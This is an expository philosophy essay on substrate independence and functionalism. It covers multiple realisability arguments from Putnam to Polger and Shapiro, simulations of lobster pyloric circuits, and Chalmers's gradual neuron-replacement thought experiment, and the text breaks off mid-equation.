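# Organisation and Material in the Mind: Substrate Independence, Computation and Mechanistic Accounts of Personality

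## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they are made of. If the thesis is true, a silicon system or a creature with an alien chemistry could think and feel as humans do, provided its parts affected one another in the right pattern. If it is false, a mind needs some property of living tissue, or of brains in particular, that no arrangement of other materials can provide. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, and neuroscientists and biologists later joined the debate.

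Researchers try to explain differences in personality, such as why one individual is bold and another anxious, by pointing to genes, brain circuits and chemical messengers. These explanations might show that the material a mind is made of matters. They might also seem to describe only machinery and leave out the person. These are separate worries, and we need some terms to keep them apart.

The *substrate* of a mind, or of any other system, is the physical material and low-level processes in which it exists. *Functional organisation* is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, described without mention of what the parts are made of. A physical state *realises* a functional role when it fills that role in a particular system. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) uses the stock example of a carburettor, which is defined by its job, so anything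 that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor.

### A drinks machine

A vending machine that sells one drink for one coin illustrates these definitions. It is adapted from a coffee machine in the University of Jena's *Finite State Machines* and is simple enough to describe completely. It has two internal states, unpaid and paid, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pressing the button.

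| Current state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Coin | Paid | Nothing |
| Unpaid | Button | Unpaid | Nothing |
| Paid | Coin | Paid | The coin back |
| Paid | Button | Unpaid | A drink |

The four rows cover every combination of state and input, so nothing about the machine's organisation, at this level of description, is missing.

Suppose an engineer builds the vending machine from levers. A falling coin tips a pivoted bar and slides off into the cash box, and a catch holds the bar down. While the bar is down, a rod connects the button to the latch on a rack of cans. Pressing the button pulls the latch, which releases a can, and also frees the catch, so the bar springs back up. While the bar is up, the rod touches nothing and pressing the button does nothing. A second coin inserted while the bar is down rolls over it into the return tray.

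Another engineer builds the machine from circuits. A memory circuit holds either a low voltage or a high one. A coin closes a switch, which sets the voltage high. An electronic gate passes the button's signal to the can-dropping motor only when the voltage is high. As the motor turns, it resets the voltage to low. While the voltage is high, an electromagnet holds a flap across the coin chute, which sends any further coin to the return tray.

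The paid state is a lowered bar in one machine and a high voltage in the other. Both count as the paid state because they have the same place in the table. A coin brings the state about, and a press of the button then yields a drink and ends it. Block says of a similar two-state device that the nature of such a state is entirely relational. One kind of physical state can also realise different functional states in different systems. A high voltage in some other machine, for example, might fill the role of "sold out".

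A device realises a table only if it would follow every row, including the rows for inputs it never receives. Suppose a device receives a coin and then a press of the button, and drops a can. These events match the table, but to realise it the device must also be one that would have given nothing, for instance, if someone had pressed the button without paying.

Functionalists propose to define mental states the way the table defines the paid state. *Functionalism* (Levin, 2004) gives a deliberately crude definition of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of neural activity fills that role in human beings, but something else might fill it in another creature. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) labels the two states of a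 Coke machine as desires for sums of money, but adds that no functionalist would mean this literally. The table functionalists propose for a mind is vastly more complicated.

*Grain* is how finely a description distinguishes a system's parts and states. At the coarsest grain, only inputs and outputs count. A handout for MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines* gives the mousetrap as an example: anything that responds to a mouse by trapping it qualifies, whatever goes on inside, whereas a vending machine of a given type must also have the right internal states. A description finer than the table could also record how many milliseconds each change of state takes, or how the machine responds to being tilted or held near a magnet. At that grain, the lever machine and the circuit machine have different organisations.

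The same holds for brains, and much of the later argument depends on it. Almost anything has the organisation of a brain if the grain is coarse enough, while at the finest grain only an atom-for-atom copy does. Saying that a silicon system "has the same organisation" as a person therefore means very little until someone specifies the grain.

*Experience* is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as feeling the pain of a burn or seeing the red of a wall. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness, and they call its felt qualities qualia. The dispute is over whether experience consists in functional roles like those the drinks machine illustrates.

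*Computation* has narrower and wider senses. In *Non-Computational Functionalism*, Piccinini (2018) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent vehicles" according to a rule. These vehicles are physical variables that matter only in how they differ from one another, as 0 differs from 1, so voltages, gears or water levels would work equally well. The part of the drinks machine that keeps track of payment fits this description, but the part that delivers the can does not, because it has to deliver actual lemonade rather than a symbol that could take another physical form.

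Finally, a *mechanistic explanation* accounts for what a whole does by describing its parts, their activities and their arrangement. Block's example is a factory. To explain how it produces refrigerators, one describes what each assembly line, worker and machine can do and how they fit together. Since the explanation depends on arrangement as well as parts, explaining something mechanistically does not imply that its material is what matters.

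### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Writers on this subject often slide between three claims:

- multiple realisability: one kind of mental state can have different kinds of physical realiser;
- organisational invariance, a principle of the philosopher David Chalmers: systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences;
- computational functionalism: the organisation that matters is computational, so that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever carries it out.

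Multiple realisability does not entail organisational invariance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates multiple realisability with memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies, a very different structure, in bees. If that is right, memory does not require one kind of tissue. But it does not follow that anything organised like a hippocampus remembers, let alone feels. Similarly, good teacups can be made from glass or porcelain, but not from pressed sugar, even in exactly the same shape.

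Some theories of consciousness hold that experience requires a particular kind of physical process, but don't restrict it to one material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes electromagnetic field theories as holding that experience depends on the electromagnetic character of interactions, which a description of the causal pattern alone leaves out. Quantum theories make the parallel claim about quantum processes. On either view, a system could have the right organisation but feel nothing because it lacked the right physics. Still, more than one material could qualify. Some quantum theorists favour microtubules, the protein filaments inside cells, but they need not say that only microtubules can support experience.

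The inference also fails in the other direction. Piccinini points out that consciousness might be entirely a matter of functional organisation even if only one kind of structure can support that organisation, in which case multiple realisability would be false in practice.

Organisational invariance does not entail computational functionalism either, because a system's organisation may include causal relations that are not computational. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this point in a short essay, *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. Just as a poison is defined by its tendency to sicken whoever swallows it, a functionalist can define pain partly by concrete effects such as screaming and avoidance. A computer model of the drinks machine would go through all four rows of the table, with symbols in place of coins and cans, but it would not dispense a drink.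 Someone who counts concrete inputs and outputs as part of the relevant organisation can therefore accept that the same organisation brings the same experience and still deny that running a program is enough for experience.

The non-computational relations may also lie inside the system. Piccinini explores the view that experience belongs to the brain's functional organisation but that computation alone is not sufficient for it. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts constrain one another, not to the program it runs. According to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), the theory requires a physical causal structure that standard computers lack. Even a computational functionalist needs a further argument to conclude that ordinary computers could be conscious, since some computation may be analogue rather than digital.

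An earlier paper, Piccinini's *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental States*, traces the confusion of functionalism with the computer model of mind to two assumptions, both of which Piccinini rejects: that every functional analysis in psychology describes a computation, and that everything can be described as computing.

### Flexibility in degrees

Substrate independence comes in degrees, although the word "independence" suggests a yes-or-no matter. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, prefer to speak of substrate flexibility, the degree to which different substrates can realise a property. A property would be completely substrate dependent if only one substrate could realise it, and completely independent if anything could. Being an ordinary hydrogen atom is near the dependent extreme, but nearly everything of interest lies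 between the two. Cups can be glass or ceramic but not air, and hard drives can be magnetic, optical or solid-state but can't be made of just any material.

The degree of substrate independence depends on how precisely the property is specified. A corkscrew can be made in many ways, but a moulded plastic corkscrew with one particular configuration can be made in far fewer, even though the same object may fit both descriptions. Similarly, many materials could be used to build a drinks machine that gives a drink for a coin, fewer to build one that does so within a hundredth of a second, and fewer still to build one that does so under water.

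Applied to minds, this splits one question into several. Having any experience at all is a coarse property, having humanlike experience is a finer one, and having exactly the headache that a certain reader has now is finer still. Pober and Schwitzgebel grant that humanlike consciousness may need something very close to human neurons. They deny that this counts against other kinds of consciousness in other materials, and they argue for such consciousness from the likely variety of life elsewhere in the universe. The distinction is sound whether or not that argument succeeds. Evidence that only a neuron can do exactly what a neuron does therefore bears on the finer properties and only weakly on the coarse one, though it is often treated as settling both.

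It also makes the extreme positions look unattractive. Nearly everyone thinks a chimpanzee's brain supports experience, even though it differs somewhat from a human one, while a block of granite presumably never will. The remaining disagreement is about how much the substrate can vary, and in which respects.

### Personality, personhood and what might be undermined

"Personality" has two senses that matter here. In the trait sense, which psychologists use, it is the lasting pattern of feeling, thought and conduct that distinguishes one individual from another, such as how sociable or careful they are. In an older sense it means *personhood*, or being someone who acts for reasons and has a special worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personalism* notes that personalists regard "personhood (or 'personality')" as the fundamental notion, one that carries an inviolable dignity.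 An illness may make an even-tempered man irritable, which changes his personality in the trait sense without making him any less a person.

Mechanistic accounts of personality might undermine the claim that organisation is what matters. Suppose that someone's sociability depended on a particular molecule, and that replacing it would change their sociability even if the substitute did the same job in the same circuits. The trait would then depend on material details as well as organisation.

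To show that a trait depends on material as well as organisation, an experiment would have to keep the organisation constant at some stated grain, vary the material, and find that the trait changed anyway. A drug that makes a shy person bold does not meet this standard, because it changes how cells affect one another, and so changes the organisation along with the chemistry. Similarly, bending the bar in the lever machine stops it selling drinks, but this does not show that drinks machines must contain bars.

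Mechanistic explanation may also seem to threaten the idea of a person. If genes, circuits and transmitters account for everything someone does, a person acting for reasons may seem to have nothing left to contribute. The encyclopedia entry describes personalist thought as developing in the nineteenth century partly in reaction to materialist and psychological determinism, and the German psychologist William Stern later built a psychology on the contrast between persons and things. A silicon mind that met every functionalist requirement would raise the same worry, because a functional organisation is as much a mechanism as a brain is. Winning the argument for personalism would therefore not show that minds need living tissue, nor would proof that organisation suffices for experience resolve the personalist's worry.

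### The main positions

Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as water is H2O. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever material fills that role. Computational functionalists go further and hold that the right computation is enough for a mental state. Biological naturalists reply that computation alone is not enough for experience, which, in the neuroscientist Anil Seth's words, quoted by Pober and Schwitzgebel, "depends on intrinsic properties of its material biological basis". Dualists believe that minds, or at least experiences, involve something non-physical. Personalists take the person as basic and refuse to reduce persons to things or mechanisms.

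Some of these views are compatible with one another. Functionalism is a view about what pains have in common, and it leaves open whether the world contains anything immaterial. Block remarks that an immaterial soul could operate a machine like the drinks machine, as long as it followed the machine's table. Most functionalists are still materialists, because they think that whatever fills the functional roles is overwhelmingly likely to be physical.

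No position on consciousness has majority support among philosophers. The latest PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, was conducted in 2020, and 1,020 respondents answered its question on consciousness. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 33.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22.0 per cent dualism and 13.3 per cent the identity theory. Panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter, drew 7.5 per cent, and eliminativism, which denies that consciousness as people usually conceive of it exists, drew 4.5 per cent. Respondents could endorse more than one view, and 29.5 per cent chose functionalism alone. The question did not list computational functionalism or biological naturalism as options, so the figures don't show how many functionalists think a computer program could be enough for consciousness.

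## The argument that one mental state can have many physical forms

Functionalism gained much of its following from an argument that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1967. The paper, which later appeared as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), attacks the identity theory and treats whether pain is a brain state as an empirical question. A cook can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is still the average energy of moving molecules. Similarly, people can know that they are in pain without knowing any neuroscience, and pain could still be a brain state. Putnam's objection to the identity theory was that another hypothesis was more likely to be true.

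### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

The other hypothesis is that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Putnam stated it in terms of *probabilistic automata*, which work like the drinks machine except that each row of the table gives probabilities. A worn drinks machine in its paid state, for instance, might drop a can 98 times in 100 when someone presses the button, and otherwise do nothing. An organism's *machine table* would be vastly larger, giving the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of an internal state and a complete set of sensory inputs. Putnam took the physical make-up of the sense organs and the organs of movement as given, but the table identifies the internal states only by these probabilities.

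Putnam calls a true statement that a system has states related as some machine table lays down a *Description* of the system. One system can have many Descriptions. The hypothesis about pain has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind. Being able to feel pain consists in having that kind of functional organisation.
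3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. Each Description of that kind goes with a particular set of sensory inputs. An organism that fits the Description is in pain if it is receiving any input from the set, and not otherwise.

Putnam conceded that the opening clause is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, and later argued that even a rock would satisfy such descriptions. The clause about parts stops a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer. Putnam only sketched the right kind of organisation. The organism needs something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. It must also rank the inputs that amount to pain very low.

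### The mammal and the octopus

An identity theorist has to name one physical-chemical state that any creature is in exactly when it is in pain. The state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses (Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain), but not in any physically possible creature that feels no pain. Any extraterrestrials that feel pain must also be in this state when they feel it.

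Putnam thought evolution could conceivably have converged on one physical correlate of pain, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. But identity theorists claimed that every psychological state has a single physical correlate, so one counterexample would refute them. Hunger would be a counterexample if it had one physical correlate in mammals and another in octopuses. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some such case exists.

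Putnam argued that the functional hypothesis does better here because we recognise these states by how animals behave. We would not call an animal thirsty if its behaviour was not directed towards drinking and did not change once it had drunk enough. All the animals we call thirsty therefore have at least roughly similar functional organisation, but their similar behaviour is a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details. Critics later asked whether this rough similarity is enough to make thirst in two species the same kind of state.

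The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least some mental kinds can have realisers of distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind can have realisers of distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

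The argument is valid, and its second premise follows from what identity is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* compares a mass of one kilogram with a mass of 2.2 pounds. If these are the same property, nothing could have one without the other. So if an octopus could be in pain without being in the state that accompanies human pain, pain is not that state. Strictly, the case only has to be possible, and many philosophers have used imaginary robots and Martians. However, anyone who doubts that silicon can feel pain will also doubt that a robot in pain is possible. The argument is stronger when it uses actual animals, and most of the later debate has been about them.

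### Payments, bridge laws and a telephone call

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to all the "special sciences", meaning every science except basic physics. He argued against a strict notion of reduction. Reducing economics to physics in this sense would require linking each economic kind to a physical kind by a *bridge law* and then deriving the laws of economics from those of physics.

Fodor's objection depends on the difference between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, or individual instances. Fodor accepted that every token event in economics is a physical event, but denied that economic types match physical types. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, quotes his example of monetary exchange, which may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. No physical kind includes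 all of these payments and nothing else.

A bridge law for payments would therefore need a disjunction on its physical side, such as "a transfer of wampum, or a transfer of banknotes, or a signature, or ...". Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would be a kind in any physical science or appear in any of its laws. On this view, psychology would still be needed however much neuroscience improved. Polger and Shapiro's *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* quotes Fodor's claim that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together".

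In 1984 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. The pedestrian will almost certainly dial 1 again, because 911 is the emergency number. We can predict this from what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. A physiological account could trace one way of learning the number, one way of noticing the crash and one sequence of muscle contractions. But each of these could happen in unlimited other ways that may have nothing in common physiologically, so an account confined to physiology would miss the generalisation that covers them.

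The example is a good argument for keeping psychology, but a weaker one against reduction. As the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1999, scientists look for depth as well as breadth, and there is no rule that the more general explanation is better. The physiological account explains how this pedestrian's finger reached the key, which the psychological generalisation leaves out.

### Identities for one kind of creature at a time

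David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 with an analogy to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if one is about this week and the other is about last week. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. There is a precedent in physics. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it is something different in a solid and different again in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. People do not conclude from these differences that thermodynamics is irreducible.

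Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turned Lewis's suggestion into a general scheme. For each type of physical structure T, there is a law of this form:

*A system of type T has mental property M if and only if it has physical property P.*

P may differ between types of structure. Kim supports the "only if" by imagining an engineer who builds a system with a psychology. To control when a mental state occurs and when it does not, the engineer needs a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient for it in that system. Kim calls the resulting reductions local.

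Identities between mental and physical states may have to be narrower than a species, because a capacity lost to brain injury sometimes returns with a different neural basis, and healthy people may also differ from one another. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) narrows the identity from human pain to "Ned-pain" and finally to "Ned-pain-now", which leaves the identity theorist with an identity for every occasion and no general theory. But variety within one system does not always prevent reduction. Countless arrangements of the same gas molecules give the same temperature, yet temperature is a textbook example of successful reduction. Those arrangements share a physical quantity, the average energy of the molecules, and nobody has found a comparable quantity for pain.

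Lewis also concedes Putnam's conclusion. If human pain is one physical state and octopus pain is another, then pain in general is not identical to either. The identity theory can then hold only for narrower kinds, such as human pain.

### Jade and the science of pain

Kim then asked why we should not say that pain is a disjunction, that is, the human pain state or the octopus pain state or any other state on the list. Putnam had dismissed this idea in a single remark. As Block explains it, Kim's own reason for distrusting such disjunctions comes from the example of jade, which is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that every sample of jade tested so far is green, but all of them are jadeite. These samples give us little reason to expect nephrite to be green. "Jade" is therefore not *projectible*, meaning that findings about some samples do not carry over to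 the rest.

This leads to a dilemma for Fodor and Putnam. If the list includes every state that could realise pain under the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the listed states. If findings carry over from one item on the list to another, the list is a genuine kind and pain can reduce to it. If they do not, findings about pain in one sort of creature do not carry over to another, and pain is no more a scientific kind than jade is. Kim concluded that there can be a science of human pain but not of pain in general.

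Block answers that how far a finding carries over to other physical forms depends on what it is about. Some facts about pain depend on the physical system that happens to produce it. Pilots in unpressurised planes during the Second World War felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic, and there is little reason to expect this in a creature with a different nervous system. Evolution or a good engineer could be expected to produce other regularities in any material. When an animal or person has learned to respond to one stimulus, the chance of the same response to another falls exponentially with how different the two seem. The psychologist Roger Shepard found this in pigeons judging colours and in people judging Morse code. So perception can be a scientific kind in some respects and not in others. Block grants Kim that there is probably no science of all possible perceivers.

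McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, disputes another step in Kim's argument. Kim holds that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its physical realiser, and infers that instances with different realisers belong to different kinds. But astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement and ignore their chemistry. Two bodies with different chemistry have different causal powers overall, but they belong to one kind because they share the powers that affect their orbits. Pains in different species might be alike in the same way. Kim's dilemma therefore does not show that a general science of pain is impossible, but it does show that Putnam and Fodor could not take one for granted.

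### Comparing minds and brains at the same grain

In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned whether mental states have such varied physical forms. They accused Putnam's followers of describing mental states broadly but brain states in fine detail. On that approach, an octopus and a person both count as hungry if each looks for food, while any small difference between their nervous systems counts as a difference in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that when both are described at the same level of detail, the same kind of mental state goes with the same kind of brain state across species. Their evidence was the success of brain mapping. Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about human vision from macaques and other animals, which would be surprising if similar functions had unrelated neural bases.

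Matching the grain is difficult in the case of memory. Humans and bees use different brain structures for memory, but John Bickle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all turn short-term memories into long-term ones with the same chain of molecular signals inside their neurons. When experimenters alter a single protein in the chain, the animals keep their short-term memory but cannot form lasting memories. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves differ between species. The physical basis of memory therefore varies in anatomy, is shared at the level of the signalling pathway, and varies again in the exact molecules. A finer grain does not always reveal more variety, and neither side can treat one level as the level of "the brain".

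In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett look for variety within a single species. In macaques, the bands of visual cortex that serve each eye vary in size from one animal to another, and the maps of cells that respond to lines at particular angles differ in detail. Even in adult animals, some of the tiny outgrowths on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over months. They also deny that multiple realisation would make brain mapping useless, because if the powers of the parts together produce the powers of the whole, knowledge of either can rule out claims about the other.

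They are right about brain mapping. Their evidence of variety is less decisive, because they concede that neuroscientists cannot yet trace these differences through the powers of neurons to a particular psychological capacity. Two macaques with different visual maps may see in exactly the same way. They may also see slightly differently, and then a difference in the brain would accompany a difference in the mind, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect.

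### Corkscrews and rewired ferrets

Lawrence Shapiro asked in 2000 what makes two realisers different. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are two ways of pulling a cork because they use different mechanisms. Making the same corkscrew in steel or aluminium does not produce two ways of pulling a cork, because the metal makes no difference to how it works.

Shapiro argued that, even in cases like these, two devices that share most of the features that matter to the job are not really different realisers. If they share few of those features, few laws will hold for both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

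Aizawa and Gillett reply that different parts can give a whole the same power. A potassium channel in a neuron's membrane consists of protein subunits that shift position when the electrical charge changes, opening a gate for potassium ions. The channel can let potassium through quickly, but no single subunit can. A different set of parts, with different powers, could in principle produce the same result, so differences among the parts need not make the whole different. This blocks the inference from varied realisers to varied mental kinds, which Kim also relies on. But it doesn't show how often a psychological capacity has such varied parts.

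With Thomas Polger, Shapiro later drew up a test for that. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* sets out its four conditions, which come to this when the sciences in question are psychology and neuroscience:

- Psychology puts the two systems in the same kind.
- Neuroscience puts them in different kinds.
- The features by which neuroscience separates them are among those that lead psychology to group them together.
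- The neural differences between them are distinct from the differences that psychology already recognises among members of the kind.

Polger and Shapiro say the systems must be "differently the same". They accept that some cases meet this condition, but believe that few mental ones do.

One of Polger and Shapiro's test cases is an experiment on ferrets. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eye so that signals from the right half of the visual field reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets had learned to respond one way to sounds and another to lights, and they gave the light response when a light appeared on the right. They could apparently see with their auditory cortex, although they missed faint or finely spaced stripes that normal ferrets could detect. Like visual cortex, the rewired cortex had developed columns of cells tuned to lines at particular angles, but the pinwheel patterns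 these cells form were only a quarter as dense. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired cortex supports vision to the extent that it resembles visual cortex and does worse where it differs.

*The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* objects that a short-sighted ferret also sees badly, yet nobody says it has a different capacity. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands identical performance. The paper also classes the rewired cortex as a third kind of tissue, because the clustering of its cells falls between that of auditory and visual cortex. But an intermediate value on a continuous scale is a weak basis for a new kind. The auditory cortex also took on much of the structure of visual cortex, so the experiment is poor evidence that vision can do without that structure.

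Polger and Shapiro's test also depends on judgements about how finely to describe the things being compared. In 2012 they argued that camera eyes and compound eyes fail the test, because the two do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely and do different things when described finely. In their 2016 book, after revising the test, they counted the same pair as a genuine case of multiple realisation.

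### Twenty million model circuits

Species differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what has stayed the same between them. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a case in which they could measure the output precisely and vary the parts one at a time. Lobsters and other crustaceans have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, which produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in bursts, always in the same order.

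The researchers simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They ran every combination:

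5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

They used two definitions of a match. Under the looser one, the bursts had to start and end in the right order in every cycle, and 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 per cent, passed. For the stricter one, the team recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed only if all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages, so a full cycle had to last between 0.952 and 2.067 seconds. There were 452,516 such circuits, or 2.2 per cent.

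The settings of these circuits had very little in common. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths. The seventh, between two of the follower cells, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues then picked circuits that came within 10 per cent of a chosen model on all 15 features. Most synapses still varied over the full range, although the speed of the rhythm depended on which version of the pacemaker neuron a circuit had.

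Some of this variation exists in real animals, since experimenters had already found severalfold differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same identified neuron. But the claim about whole circuits relied on the simulation, which left out two types of cell. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenged this claim in *Models wagging the dog*, comparing it with their own experiments and models and questioning whether a database of simulated circuits can settle such a matter at all. The simulation shows that widely different circuits could produce the rhythm, but not that lobsters use the whole range.

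The study supports Putnam's side at the level of individual synapses and membrane properties. Hundreds of thousands of different settings of these parts produce the rhythm, so the rhythm can't be identical to any one of them. Aizawa calls this general pattern compensation, in which a change in one part makes up for a change in another. But the study doesn't threaten the identity theory at a coarser level of description. Every model has the same types of cell joined by the same types of synapse, and a neuroscientist would call them all pyloric circuits. Polger and Shapiro could reasonably class the differences as variation within one neural kind.

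Two circuits with the same rhythm may still have different functional organisations, just as two machines that both give a drink for a coin may treat a second coin differently. A device realises a table only if it would follow every row, and the test covered just one condition. In living animals, chemical signals called neuromodulators switch the circuit between many different patterns. Prinz and colleagues note that many of the models that passed might fail if they also had to respond properly to these signals.

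### What follows if the argument succeeds

If the argument succeeds, pain and hunger are not single physical kinds, and identity theorists must settle for narrower kinds such as human pain. Some of its supporters have claimed much more. Putnam wrote in 1975 that "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter", which Aizawa and Gillett quote with disapproval. The evidence from octopuses does not support this stronger claim. Block points out that teacups can think and talk in Disney films, but that the laws of nature allow only certain structures to do so in reality. He guesses that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. Even among the model circuits, which differed only in their settings, almost 98 per cent failed the stricter test. How tight the limits are for minds is an open question, and some philosophers, including Rosa Cao, doubt that anything much unlike a neuron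 could do what a neuron does.

The argument also does not show that computation is enough for a mind. Polger and Shapiro suspect that the argument has stayed popular because people think of the mind as a program, and a program can run on many machines. They reply that a process can resemble computation without being computation. Digestion turns an input, undigested food, into an output, digested food, but that does not make the stomach a computer.

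In 1988 Putnam turned the argument against functionalism itself, arguing that one kind of mental state can occur in systems in different computational states, as well as in systems made of different materials. For comparison, a second drinks machine might have an extra internal state, which it enters after every tenth sale to run a check. Its machine table would differ from the original machine's, but both machines could be in the condition of having received payment. If beliefs are like that, a belief is not identical to one state in one machine table, just as it is not identical to one state of the brain.

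Putnam's later argument concerns whether a particular computation is necessary for a mental state. The animal evidence doesn't show whether any computation is sufficient, which is a separate question. Octopuses, macaques, ferrets and lobsters all have living nervous systems, so a biological naturalist can accept all these cases and still deny that a computer could feel pain.

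## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

All the animals compared so far have living neurons, so comparing them cannot show whether experience needs living neurons. A direct test would keep a brain's organisation the same and change only its material. Nobody can do this, but Chalmers (1995) imagines it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He replaces a person's neurons with silicon parts one at a time and asks what would happen to the person's experience along the way.

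### What the principle claims

Chalmers's aim is to defend organisational invariance. This is the principle that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. To specify a functional organisation in his sense, one has to state:

1. how many components the system has;
2. how many different states each component can be in;
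3. how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the system's inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states of the components.

In its table, the drinks machine is one component with two states, whereas a brain described neuron by neuron has about a hundred billion components. A physical system realises the organisation if its parts match the specification in all three respects.

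At a coarse grain, a brain probably has an organisation with just two components, the left and right hemispheres, and many quite different things could share that organisation. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. A system is a *functional isomorph* of another if it has the same organisation at this grain and is in a corresponding state at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as a functional isomorph of a waking one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) keeps the principle but adds that researchers should identify the relevant organisation from the system's own dynamics and test it by intervening on the system, instead of postulating a level of description.

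The principle is a claim about the laws of nature, not about logic. Chalmers argues only that, in the actual world, an isomorph could not lack experiences (*absent qualia*) or have different ones, such as blue where the original sees red (*inverted qualia*). He grants that we can conceive of such cases, and they may even be logically possible. But we can also conceive of a world without relativity, and that is not evidence against relativity in ours. A dualist can agree with Chalmers, since the laws of nature might connect a brain's organisation to experiences that are not themselves physical.

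Earlier opponents of functionalism relied mostly on outlandish examples, such as the population of China organised to work like a brain. Many people find it incredible that this population would have an experience of its own. Chalmers replies that it seems just as incredible for a hundred billion neurons to have one, yet they do. Such intuitions don't settle the dispute, so he designed the replacement arguments to resolve it.

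### Joe at the basketball game

Suppose that Chalmers has a silicon isomorph, Robot, which has no experiences because it consists of chips. Chalmers and Robot are then the two ends of a series. In the first step, a surgeon replaces one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into signals that the surrounding neurons can use. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the converters between them can go. Blocks of silicon grow in this way until no neurons remain. If the brain's other cells, such as glia, also affect how it works, the surgeon replaces those as well. The brain stays connected to the body throughout, and every system in the series says and does what Chalmers would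 have said and done. (Whether a chip could really match a neuron is a separate question. Here Chalmers assumes that it could.)

Since Chalmers has experiences and Robot has none, experience must disappear somewhere in the series, either all at once or little by little.

If experience disappears all at once, then replacing a single neuron wipes it out, however rich it was. Someone could switch back and forth between the neuron and its chip and make the experience blink on and off. If that neuron were itself replaced piece by piece, a few molecules would determine whether the experience existed. Chalmers objects that this would be a brute discontinuity unlike anything in the known laws of nature, and that any particular point for it, such as 50 or 25 per cent replacement, would be arbitrary. The blinking is the weaker part of this objection. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the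 Fading Qualia Argument* that ordinary experience may consist of separate frames with gaps that nobody would notice.

Small causes do sometimes have large effects, and in 2024 the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez used this to defend sudden loss. They imagined that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation

*rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵,*

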